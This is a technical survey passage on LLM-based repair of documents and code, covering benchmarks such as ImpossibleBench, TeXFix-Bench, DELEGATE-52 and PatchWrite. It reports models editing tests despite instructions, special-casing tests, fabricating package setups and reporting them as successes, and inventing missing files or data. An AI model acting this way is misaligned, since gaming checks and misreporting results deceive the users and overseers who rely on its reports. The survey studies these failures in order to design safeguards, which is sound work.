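Those older tools took a faulty program and a set of tests, then tried small changes until the program passed. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published repairs, or *patches*, from three such tools. They also built their own tool, Kali, which could only remove functionality from a program.

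| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs correctly fixed | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | New tool | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Many reported fixes were wrong but passed because the test scripts were weak. Some scripts checked only that the patched program exited with code zero, so they accepted wrong output. A render check that reads only the exit code has the same flaw.

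Most of the patches that passed amounted to deleting code or returning early from a function. Some removed features that users wanted, and some introduced security holes. Kali did at least as well as the other tools, which suggests that their more elaborate searches added little on these bugs.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. GenProg produced no patches. For a document service, that would be an improvement, because the manager would get an error message instead of a report with the wrong total.

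In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues studied the problem using 998 faulty versions of six small programs from an introductory programming course. They used two independent sets of tests. The instructor had written one set from the assignment, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a correct solution. A repair tool used one set to build a patch, and the researchers checked the patch with the other. A patch *overfits* if it passes the tests used to build it but fails the independent ones.

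The tools' patches often overfitted and broke behaviour that the repair tests had not covered. Tests that exercised more of the program led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse.

Trimming the patches to their smallest form did not reduce overfitting. A small edit can still hide an error, for example when a model changes a single formula to return zero.

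These were very short programs by beginners, but document systems can use the same method. The render check can guide the repair loop, while a separate comparison with the source data tests the result.

### Models that pass the test and break the request

Unlike the older tools, a language model can read the request as well as the tests, so it could refuse a repair that passes the tests but breaks the request. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examined how often models do this. The researchers altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests conflicted with them. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

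GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects that researchers had made impossible to solve correctly by changing one expected answer in the tests. It passed 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. In one case, two tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 created a special value that counted as equal to any text, so both tests passed.

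The researchers also changed the conditions to see what would reduce the cheating.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Let models submit several times, with feedback | Average cheating rose from 33% to 38%, and success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83% |
| Use the strictest prompt instead of a looser one | GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on large projects |
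| Hide the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but models solved fewer of the original tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Models could no longer edit the tests, but other tricks still worked |
| Let models stop and ask for a person | Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

The 2025 models in this study are now old, and its tests were deliberately wrong, whereas a render check is more often incomplete than wrong. Matter's experiments are closer to repairing a broken report, because the agents lacked packages that the projects needed. The agents could not get these packages legitimately, so they could pass the tests only by writing a fake replacement or changing the tests.

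All 16 runs of an agent system called SetupX ended in fabrication when the prompt had no rule against it. When Matter added an explicit rule to the prompt, 15 of 24 runs still ended in fabrication. SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, mostly reported the fabricated setups as successes.

Matter then built a simpler agent and gave it both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated in any of the 16 runs. In Repo2Run, the same approach worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. The samples are small, but the results agree with those in *ImpossibleBench*. A repair loop should therefore let the model report that it can't fix the document and treat that report as an acceptable result.

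Models differ in how readily they report a problem. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes trials in which researchers deleted a file containing a fact the agent needed. Anthropic's Opus, running in Claude Code, reported the missing file in all eight trials. The smaller Haiku model invented the file in three of eight. Two other coding agents, Codex CLI and opencode, never reported the problem and confidently made wrong edits.

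Jamie Twiss, of Carrington Labs, gave models Python code that referred to a nonexistent column, a fault much like "Wset". According to AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), GPT-4 handled it well in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, while GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong solution every time. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) adds that the older models tended to point out the missing column or add defensive checks. This one small test doesn't show that newer models are worse in general.

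### Pages that run while their content is wrong

A working page can contain serious errors even when nobody has tried to cheat. *InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on 150 tasks that involved building web pages to demonstrate ideas in mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and computer science. Automated scripts moved the sliders and pressed the buttons, then checked whether the page responded correctly. A vision model compared screenshots with reference pictures and a checklist.

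About 90% of the scripted action sequences ran on GPT-5's pages, but the pages averaged only 57 out of 100 for visual and scientific correctness. GPT-5 passed every functional test on 16% of the tasks, and no other model did better. One page showing a weight on a spring scored 83 for resembling the reference picture but 32 for correctness, because the spring was drawn incorrectly.

The researchers also inspected 90 pages from three models by hand and found logical or scientific errors in 53% and wrong numbers or settings in 48%. These results show how much can be wrong with a page that a repair loop would accept because its controls work. The study tested newly written pages, so it doesn't measure how often repairs mask errors.

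Charts can also look complete but show inaccurate data. In *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, inaccurate data accounted for about 51% of the errors in newly created spreadsheet charts, and faults in the chart's structure for about 11%. A check that only confirms the presence of axes, labels and bars would miss the inaccurate data.

Parris used a scanner that flags code likely to conceal its own errors. The main comparison covered 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, compared with 0.242 for the human files. The scanner found 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human files.

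The evidence for a difference is much weaker for silent fallbacks, where code switches to a default or a second method without reporting it, than for swallowed exceptions. The scanner found 33 silent fallbacks in the AI files and 35 in the human ones. The scanner can't detect whether a programmer meant to ignore an error, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of software.

Asking another model to review the code may not help much. In Parris's comparison on three files, the scanner recorded 22 failed checks, and a language model judged that 17 of them passed. Parris tested only one model, and the scanner's findings can be wrong.

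### Checks that miss a masked error

A masked error can spread because the next step receives data that looks normal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four AI agents by creating faults in the tools they used to read files, databases and web services. The agents presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of 2,100 runs. The rate was 15.3% when the system denied access to the data and 38.3% when a tool returned only part of it. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

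Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked the agents' answers against the tools' output. It could recalculate sums, for example, and prompt the agent to revise a wrong answer. This cut the overall rate of fabricated answers to 10.8%, but for partial data the rate fell only to 32.1%. Recalculating a sum from half the rows gives the same wrong total. A content check for a report should therefore read the original source, not the values the script has already loaded.

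The check can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI system in daily use whose audit counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, and then printed "all invariants hold". In the same system, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. The developers noticed only when they introduced a fault on purpose to test a new check and it still passed. A document service can test its content check the same way, by giving it a sales report with an incorrect total of 325 and confirming that the check rejects it.

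A test written by a model can pass without checking anything important if it lacks the right assertion, the statement that compares a result with what it should be. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) analysed 660 generated tests, all of which ran. Missing assertions made up more than 44% of the faults in the tests written by coding agents.

### When a partial document is better than none

Rejecting every incomplete document has a cost too. If one chart in a 40-page report fails an hour before a meeting, most people would rather have the other pages than an error message. A visible warning also turns a hidden error into a reported one. The sales report could print this under its chart:

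> West is missing because the script could not read its column. The total for the other three regions is 325.

This works under certain conditions:

- The warning appears in the document, next to the gap. A note in the log or chat won't reach someone who receives only the PDF.
- The document marks the value as missing instead of showing zero.
- Every total, average or conclusion that depends on the missing value carries a new label or is left out.
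- The remaining content is useful without the missing part. A report that exists to give the company's total sales fails this condition, while a long report that lacks one photograph probably meets it.
- A person will read the document before acting on it. A program that extracts the total may never read the warning.

The last problem calls for a status that other software can read. *SPL* (2026), a language for AI workflows, can return a partial result with a label such as "budget_exceeded". Agents can also label incomplete work. In *DeployBench* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini stopped and marked the job "PARTIAL" when it could not finish building an old research program.

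A specific warning is more useful than general caution. The manager can't tell from "Some figures may be incomplete" that West is missing or that the total is too low. A warning also doesn't recover any data. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined agents that query online data services, and 94 of its 192 full runs ended with an empty result. Most of the answers included some caution, but only 11 of the 94 runs had tried a different search value, and none of those 11 recovered the data.

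A service should therefore offer a partial document only after repair has failed or time has run out. In the sales report, correcting one word would restore the West figure from the uploaded table, so leaving the figure out would be a poor result even with an accurate warning.

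## Repairs that change what the document says

A repair can fix one fault and cause another. Suppose the LaTeX version of the sales report fails its render check because of an unescaped underscore in "regional_sales.csv". The model correctly adds a backslash, but it returns the whole source and leaves out the note "Figures exclude returns." The report now compiles, with four correct bars and a total of 410. It also passes a content check against the manager's table, because the note was never in the table.

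This kind of repair removes the original error rather than hiding it. To find the missing note, the system has to compare the repaired report with the text from before the repair, which can be difficult if the broken source never produced a page. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately breaking working documents, so they know exactly what each repair should restore.

### Breaking 10,437 documents

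Venkateshmurthy built TeXFix-Bench, released in August 2026, using 168 real LaTeX crashes as a guide to what usually goes wrong. Two people sorted the crashes into 18 categories. After unrecognised commands, the largest specific categories were wrongly encoded characters (9.5%), unbalanced braces and faulty math mode (8.9% each), and picture commands (7.1%). The two often disagreed, partly because one used 22 labels and the other 120, so these shares are approximate.

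Venkateshmurthy then wrote 48 small programs (25 for LaTeX, 15 for Typst and 8 for Markdown) that each damage a document in one way. For example, one deletes a closing brace, and another adds a package that needs shell escape. The LaTeX faults are based on the real crashes, and the Typst and Markdown faults are analogies to them.

The programs turned 743 openly licensed documents into 10,437 broken ones: 6,568 in LaTeX, 3,263 in Typst and 606 in Markdown. Seven models tried to repair them. Each model received the broken source with the instruction "Preserve all content; change only what is needed to make the document compile cleanly." It had one attempt and had to return the complete source. It did not see the compiler's error message, which is the main clue that a repair loop provides.

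### Two compile rates

The table covers the 6,613 documents that all seven models attempted. An answer is "usable" if the service running the model returned a complete reply.

| Model | Usable answers | Compiled, out of usable answers | Compiled, out of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Codestral-2508 | 99.8% | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.7% | 77.6% | 77.4% |
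| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.8% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.8% | 86.9% | 65.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.2% | 93.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 60.1% | 94.4% | 56.7% |

When Qwen3.7-max returned a usable answer, the document compiled 94.4% of the time, the highest rate of the seven models. But four attempts in ten gave no usable answer, so only 56.7% of all attempts produced a document that compiled, the lowest of the seven. The 94.4% rate is the better measure of the model's skill, but a user of that service would have experienced the 56.7% rate.

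Some answers were missing because Venkateshmurthy limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), too few to return a long document in full. With a limit of 16,384, 77% of the 1,947 cut-off attempts that were rerun produced a document that compiled. For Qwen3.7-max the figure was 90%, which would raise its rate over all attempts from 56.1% to an estimated 66.7%, though Grok-4.3 would still lead.

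A model that returned only the changed lines would rarely reach such a limit.

### Which documents and faults were harder

Markdown was the easiest format, with 90.2% of all attempts compiling, followed by LaTeX with 74.2% and Typst with 60.3%. The Markdown result is weak evidence of skill, since some of the damaged files converted without any repair. Venkateshmurthy suggests that models have seen less Typst in training.

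Among faults with at least 20 usable answers, a missing import in Typst was the hardest to repair. Only 17.5% of usable answers compiled, probably because the model had to work out which outside package the document had been using. A LaTeX package that needed shell escape was the next hardest, with 31.8% compiling. The model could not turn on shell escape from inside the document, so it had to remove the package or find a substitute. Removing the package was a correct repair because the benchmark had added it. In an author's own paper, the same edit could remove the colour from every code listing or delete the listings.

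In a smaller test, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 77.8% of documents with a deleted package line to compile, but only 5.6% of its answers matched the original source exactly. Exact matching is a strict test, because different sources can produce the same page. But models often invented a replacement package or deleted the text that depended on the missing one.

The artificial faults were easier to repair than real ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 90.5% of documents with simple damage, such as a misspelled command, and 81.3% of documents with faults modelled on the 18 categories. On 88 of the real crashes, it got 59 documents (67.0%) to compile. It fixed all nine faulty math delimiters and all five brace errors, but only four of ten unrecognised commands, three of eight encoding faults and one of four missing files. These samples are small, but the benchmark has no encoding or missing-file faults in LaTeX,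 so its compile rates may overstate how often the model can fix documents that people actually break.

### Scoring the text of a repaired document

To measure content, Venkateshmurthy compiled each repaired document, extracted the text from the PDF and compared it with the text of the original. The score is:

```
              2 × length of the longest common subsequence
score = ---------------------------------------------------------
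        tokens in the original text + tokens in the repaired text
```

In this formula, a token is roughly a word or a number. The *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of tokens that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. Scores range from 0 for texts with no tokens in common to 1 for identical texts. Venkateshmurthy treated a score below 0.95 as a material change.

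Suppose the sales report contains exactly 100 tokens. The table shows how several kinds of damage would score.

| Change to the report | Tokens in common | Score | Flagged at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number changes | 99 | 0.99 | No |
| East becomes 101 and the total becomes 401 | 98 | 0.98 | No |
| A nine-token note disappears | 91 | 0.953 | No |
| A 12-token sentence disappears | 88 | 0.936 | Yes |
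| A 20-token paragraph moves from the start to the end | 80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| The chart disappears, if it is a picture | 100 | 1.00 | No |

For the 12-token sentence, the two texts have 100 and 88 tokens and their common subsequence has 88, so the score is 176/188, or about 0.94. The changed number gets a higher score, 198/200 or 0.99, but a reader of a sales report would usually worry more about it.

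A long document can also lose more text than a short one and get the same score. A 10,000-token paper, for example, can lose about 950 tokens, or roughly two pages, and still score 0.95.

### How often the text changed

Venkateshmurthy scored 28,129 repairs that compiled. The count excludes answers identical to the original source, which have no changes to measure, and documents whose PDFs contain no text. The median score was 1.0 for every model, so at least half of the scored repairs left the text unchanged. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), a paper on automatic changes to configuration files, similarly acknowledges that a leading model copies files faithfully most of the time. It objects to whole-file rewriting partly because the same request can produce a different file on each run.

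The remaining repairs include some serious losses. The share of compiling repairs that scored below 0.95 ranged from 13.6% for Grok-4.3 to 18.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, and the share below 0.90 ranged from 8.1% to 11.9% across models. Every model had been told to preserve all content.

| Model | Average text score | Scored below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-max | 0.971 | 13.9% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.966 | 13.6% |
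| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.965 | 13.9% |
| Codestral-2508 | 0.964 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.962 | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.958 | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.955 | 18.5% |

A service that chose its model by compile rate alone could end up with one that often alters the text. Llama 4 Maverick compiled more documents than four of the other models but altered the text most often. Qwen3.7-max had the lowest compile rate over all attempts but the highest average text score. Its text score may be inflated, though, because the content test didn't score its cut-off answers, many of which were for long documents.

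Markdown probably raises the shares of repairs scoring below 0.95. Its average score was 0.847, against 0.975 for LaTeX and 0.970 for Typst, because models reformat Markdown freely and the test compared the HTML produced from it. Venkateshmurthy also breaks down the share below 0.95 by difficulty, reporting 10.4% for the simplest faults and 13.5% for the hardest. Both figures are lower than any model's overall share, which suggests that they exclude Markdown. If so, roughly one in eight or nine compiling repairs to LaTeX and Typst documents changed the text materially.

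Some low scores are false alarms, because the comparison can count a word as changed when the PDF only stores it differently, for example with "fi" as a single joined character. This matters most at a strict threshold such as 0.99. Between 26.9% and 35.5% of repairs scored below that, and some of them may have lost no content.

TeXFix-Bench is also the work of one author, who was one of the two people who labelled the crashes. Its documents are mostly public templates and examples, so they may differ from long reports full of private data. Grok-4.3 was the only closed model from a leading American laboratory, and newer models would probably do better. Error messages would help too, because a message that names line 40 gives a model less reason to change line 200. However, the benchmark did not test whether models given error messages would leave more of the text alone.

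### Damage that builds up over many edits

A repair loop may edit the same document several times, and the user may then ask for further changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what happens to a document over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, tests general editing, not repair, so it shows how well models preserve content but not how often a repair goes wrong.

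The method depends on reversible edits. In one task, the model splits the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts, so the researchers don't need to write a correct answer for each task. They chained ten of these round trips, giving 20 interactions, and nobody corrected mistakes along the way. The documents came from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation and cooking.

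Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The recipe program gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. They also tried general measures of similarity, including judgments by GPT-5.4, but these explained at most 25% of the variation in the specialised scores. The text score in TeXFix-Bench is also a general measure, so it probably misses some of the same errors.

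The table gives the scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models. Laban and colleagues tested tools on only four of them.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | After 20, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

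By the end, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, although the averages make it look gradual. GPT-5.4 had at least one of these round trips in 55% of its runs. A user who stops checking after the first few edits look clean could therefore miss one that ruins a table.

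Stronger models' errors were also harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which counting rows or sections can detect. The best models tended to keep every item but get some wrong.

Length made a large difference. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

Most repairs should do less damage than the edits in DELEGATE-52. Laban and colleagues found that tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were much harder than local ones. Adding a missing brace is a local edit, but converting a report to a different template because the old one won't compile is closer to what DELEGATE-52 measures.

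### Did the tools get a fair test?

Giving models tools to read files, write files and run code made the results in DELEGATE-52 slightly worse, lowering the final score by about six points on average and by three for GPT-5.4. Tools should help preserve a document, because a model can change one line with a command and leave the rest untouched, but the models often rewrote whole files. Reading through the tools also gave them two to five times as much text to process. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits, and GPT-5.4 for 45%.

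Willison found this result suspicious. In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, he pointed out that reading a file and writing it all back is the same risky process with an extra step. The tested system lacked the commands that modern coding agents have for replacing an exact piece of text or inserting new text. He acknowledged that a model could have written Python code to do the same job, but expected an experienced engineer to get better scores by improving the tools.

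The researchers had already described their tool system as basic. In the same month, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* called the benchmark a stress test and said the system does not represent commercial products built for particular kinds of work. The note also said such products can limit the damage with checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of the reduction.

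The objection is a good reason not to conclude that tools are useless. It doesn't affect the main result, which came from models without tools. Many simple repair loops, including the one in Paper2Video, still have the model return the whole source.

Rewriting a whole file can lose text even when the model copies its version perfectly. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a shared LaTeX paper in order to change its title. Before the agent finishes, another author rewrites part of the paper. The agent then saves its older copy over the file and erases that author's work. The paper compiles and has the right title, so neither the render check nor a check that the request was fulfilled would detect the loss.

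Newer models would probably score higher on DELEGATE-52. GPT-4o, from November 2024, finished at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, finished at 71.5. Models released since then appear to have no published scores.

### Coding agents editing Word files

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, partly answers Willison's objection because it tested real coding agents that could choose how to edit. It took 280 objects from real Word documents, such as headings, tables and charts, and reset the formatting of each one for the agent to restore. In the hardest version, the agent had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document. One instruction for this version told the agent to change only that object and keep all content and text exactly the same.

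Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the best system overall, left everything outside the requested edit intact in 89.6% of the hardest tasks. In the remaining tasks, roughly one in ten, a request about a single object changed the text, spread new formatting to other objects, or shifted the document's structure. The figure counts stray formatting as well as lost words, so it doesn't measure content change alone. These tasks are formatting edits rather than repairs, but they are closer to repair than the tasks in DELEGATE-52 because each involves a small, local change.

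Some agents unpacked the Word file, edited the XML inside and repacked it. Ding and colleagues found that this could break links between parts of the file even when the edit looked correct. Word then failed to open the document or dropped the changes without warning.

Page images are a poor way to find small changes like these. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 images of the pages before and after the changes, with a checklist of 81 formatting properties, and asked which had changed. About three-quarters of its answers were right, but it found only 35% of the changes and often missed differences in fonts and line spacing. The test did not cover wording, which a program can compare directly. Comparing the sales report's source before and after the repair would show both the backslash that the repair required and the unrelated deletion of the note about returns.

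## Keeping repairs small and reversible

Comparing the source before and after a repair shows what the model changed. A system can also use that comparison to decide whether to keep the repair. An *acceptance rule* sets the conditions that an edit must meet before it replaces the current version. If the edit fails any of them, the system rolls back to that version.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes an acceptance rule for research papers. The system revises LaTeX drafts written by a language model. The larger writing system it belongs to used to rewrite a whole section to fix a single fault. PatchWrite has the model replace a few lines instead, using an edit format from PaperSolver, an earlier paper-writing agent.

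### PatchWrite's acceptance rule

The model receives the source with a number in front of each line. It replies with a range of lines and the new text for that range. PatchWrite then takes these steps:

1. It rejects the edit if the range covers more than 40 lines, runs past the end of the file or has no replacement text.
2. It makes the change in a copy of the document.
3. It deletes leftover files from earlier runs and compiles the copy.
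4. It rejects the copy if the PDF is missing or almost empty, or if the log contains a phrase such as "fatal error" or "emergency stop".
5. It looks up every citation key, which is the short label that links a citation to its bibliography entry. The key must appear in the bibliography, in a stored map of citations or in the document as it was before the edit.
6. It looks up every reported result in the log of the experiments.
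7. If the copy passes, it replaces the document. Otherwise the document stays as it was.

A citation or number that passes the lookup is *attested*. Rollback takes no extra work, because PatchWrite doesn't change the document until the copy has passed.

The log scan covers only serious errors. A reference to a missing section produces a warning, so it could pass. None of the phrases Yang lists matches LaTeX's message about a missing dollar sign either, so the rule depends on the compile step to report that failure.

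### The "12 layers" example

One of Yang's test papers describes a neural network and then gives its accuracy. In shortened form, the lines are:

```
 9 | The encoder uses 12 layers.
10 | \section{Results}
11 | Accuracy was 91.4 \cite{lee2019}.
```

To create a fault, a script changes the citation on line 11 to "fake2024", which has no entry in the bibliography. PatchWrite's repair replaces that line and nothing else:

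```
EDIT 11 11
Accuracy was 91.4 \cite{lee2019}.
```

The alternative is to rewrite the whole block. In Yang's test, the rewrite also restores the citation, but line 9 now gives the encoder 16 layers. Both versions compile and cite the right paper, so a reader who didn't already know the number of layers would have no reason to suspect the rewrite.

The check on numbers did not prevent this error. Yang's results list the rewritten papers as passing the evidence check, even though the number 16 was wrong. PatchWrite's version kept the "12 layers" line because the edit did not touch it. If the repair to the sales report had changed only the line with the underscore, it could not have removed a note about returns from another line.

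A limit of 40 lines is loose for a short document. In the test paper, a single permitted edit could have replaced all three lines above. A service could set a lower limit for short files, or allow more lines only when the reported fault spans them.

### What the scripted tests show

Yang wrote 24 short papers and put eight different faults into each, one at a time, which gave 192 repair jobs. Four of the faults, such as an unmatched brace or an undefined command, stopped the paper from compiling. The paper still compiled with the other four, which were a fake citation, an accuracy of 99.9, a leftover "TODO" line, and two swapped results.

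No model took part in this test. A script supplied a known repair for each fault, under four conditions.

| Condition | Edits accepted | Papers that kept "12 layers" |
|---|---|---|
| Section rewrite | 192 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| PatchWrite | 192 of 192 | 192 of 192 |
| PatchWrite, with a forced LaTeX error | 0 of 192 | 192 of 192 |
| PatchWrite, evidence check off, with a fake citation added | 192 of 192 | 192 of 192 |

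In the section rewrites in the first row, the script changed 12 to 16 every time, whatever fault it was repairing, so the test doesn't measure how often a real model makes such a change. It does show that a paper can compile after one, and that a one-line edit avoids it. The content losses in TeXFix-Bench are better evidence of how often real models make these changes.

Yang describes the third condition inconsistently. In the abstract and results table, it is PatchWrite with the compile check turned off, but turning off a check cannot cause every edit to fail. In the method and analysis sections, the script inserts a command that raises an error, LaTeX still writes a PDF, and the log scan rejects the edit, so the compile check must have been on. The test was also easy because the scan's list of phrases includes a marker for this forced error.

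In the last row, the evidence check was off, and PatchWrite accepted a citation to a paper that did not exist because LaTeX still produces a PDF when a citation key is invented.

Yang and a friend also compared 16 pairs of the finished PDFs without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred PatchWrite's version every time. However, they were asked to choose the better paper if the facts must not change, and every rewritten paper had the wrong number of layers. Both methods got full marks for repairing the original fault.

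In the paper, Yang discloses an affiliation with Solus, the writing platform that uses PatchWrite. Records from the platform suggest that the faults in the tests also occur in real drafts. Of 157 saved evidence checks, 45 had failed, each because a number in a table was missing from the experiment log. Of 156 LaTeX files, 40 had unmatched braces. These records don't show how well PatchWrite repaired the drafts, and some of the missing numbers may have been correct results that nobody had logged.

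### When a model proposes the edit

Yang then repeated the 192 jobs with a real model, Qwen3.7-plus. The model received the numbered source, the experiment log and a one-line description of the fault, and had one attempt. Yang later changed the prompt and reran the test, then tried the new prompt on a second model, Kimi K2.6.

| Result | Qwen, first prompt | Qwen, new prompt | Kimi, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
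| Edits accepted | 144 (75%) | 192 (100%) | 168 (87.5%) |
| Faults fixed, out of accepted edits | 93.75% | 84.9% | 91.1% |
| Faults fixed, out of all 192 jobs | 135 (70.3%) | 163 (84.9%) | 153 (79.7%) |

With the first prompt, all 48 rejected edits came from two faults, the "TODO" line and the undefined command. Fixing either one meant deleting a line, so Qwen sent an empty replacement, which PatchWrite rejects because its edit format has no way to delete. Yang added an instruction to the prompt to replace the line with a comment, which LaTeX ignores. PatchWrite then accepted every edit.

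With the new prompt, the number of faults fixed rose from 135 to 163, but the share of accepted edits that fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%. The share fell because Yang's test checks whether a fault is gone by searching the source for the faulty text.

In all 24 jobs with an undefined command, Qwen put a percent sign in front of the command, which turned the rest of the line into a comment. The command no longer ran and the page was fine, but the test still found the command in the source and counted the fault as unfixed. With the first prompt, PatchWrite had rejected those 24 edits, so they did not count against the share. If a disabled command counts as fixed, the new prompt fixed 187 of the 192 faults.

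Of Kimi's 24 rejected edits, 23 were for a different fault, a quotation block with no closing command, which the new sentence in the prompt did not mention. The sentence therefore corrected one model's habit, but the edit format still lacked a delete command. Adding one would be a more general solution.

Kimi also did poorly on the broken formula, fixing nine of the 23 papers in which PatchWrite accepted its edit. In many of the others, it typeset the 12 in "12 layers" as a formula instead of removing the stray dollar sign, so the number was right but the source didn't match the original exactly. Yang ran each job only once per prompt and model, and the papers were much shorter than real ones.

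### What the rule still accepts

A lookup can confirm that a citation exists, but not that it supports the sentence. In one job, Qwen replaced "fake2024" with "smith2020", a real entry in the paper's bibliography. PatchWrite accepted the edit, although Smith was the source for the encoder design, not the accuracy figure. It would also accept a citation to an invented paper if that paper were in the bibliography.

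Numbers have the same problem. If a repair to the sales report swapped North's 120 and East's 110, every number would still appear in the manager's table and the total would still be 410. A content check needs to compare each value with its own column.

The rule can also reject correct numbers. The total of 410 doesn't appear in the manager's table, because the script computes it. A service using this kind of lookup would have to add computed values to the record or recalculate them during the check.

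More seriously, the rule tests what a document contains after an edit but not what the edit removed. Deleting "Figures exclude returns." would pass because it introduces no new citation or number. Replacing a 30-line chart with one comment would also pass if the rest of the document compiled. A service should also reject any deletion that the fault doesn't justify.

If the model sends an invalid edit, or a check rejects it, the writing system falls back to rewriting the whole section so that the job can finish. This brings back the risk that PatchWrite was meant to remove, on jobs where the model is already performing poorly. With Qwen and the first prompt, a quarter of the jobs would have ended in such a rewrite.

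Yang calls the fallback "the real production risk" and recommends counting how often it happens and telling users why it happened. Returning the last good version with an error message would be safer. The user could then decide whether a rewritten section is worth the extra checking.

### Fixed rules for Word files

Automatic repair is easiest to trust when a fault has only one sensible correction. Anthropic's *docx documents*, Claude's instructions for Word files, lists what automatic repair will and won't fix.

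| Fault in the Word file | Automatic repair |
|---|---|
| An internal ID number above the permitted limit | Creates a valid ID |
| Text that begins or ends with a space, without the setting that preserves it | Adds the setting |
| Malformed XML, such as a missing closing tag | None |
| An element inside another that may not contain it | None |
| A missing link between two parts of the file | None |
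| Other violations of the format's rules | None |

Neither repair requires knowing what the document is about. A new ID changes no words, and the space setting keeps the author's words apart, so that "The term is " and "60 days" don't run together. To repair a missing link, however, a program would have to work out which picture belongs in the gap, and it could choose the wrong one.

A later version of the instructions, Anthropic's *Docx*, drops this list and says only that automatic repair "fixes common issues". The list was more useful to anyone who needs to know which changes the repair can make without a decision by the model or the user.

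Some tools use a confidence score to determine which repairs to make automatically. LinkML is a system for describing data, and one of its tools checks quotations against the publications they come from. LinkML's *repair validation errors* gives the example of changing "CO2" to "CO₂" to match the source. The tool makes such a repair automatically if the confidence score is at least 0.95. Between 0.80 and 0.95 it suggests a repair for review, and between 0.50 and 0.80 it flags the quotation for a person to check. Below 0.50, it recommends removing the quotation. A dry run shows the proposed repairs without making them.

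The repair instructions for contextlint, a tool that checks documentation, separate automatic repairs from those that need approval by their effect on meaning. The assistant corrects typos and adds missing headings automatically, but it always asks before deleting a reference or making up a value. This division is sensible, except that the assistant also puts filler in empty table cells automatically. In a sales table, an empty cell may be the only sign that a figure is missing.

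### Tracked changes

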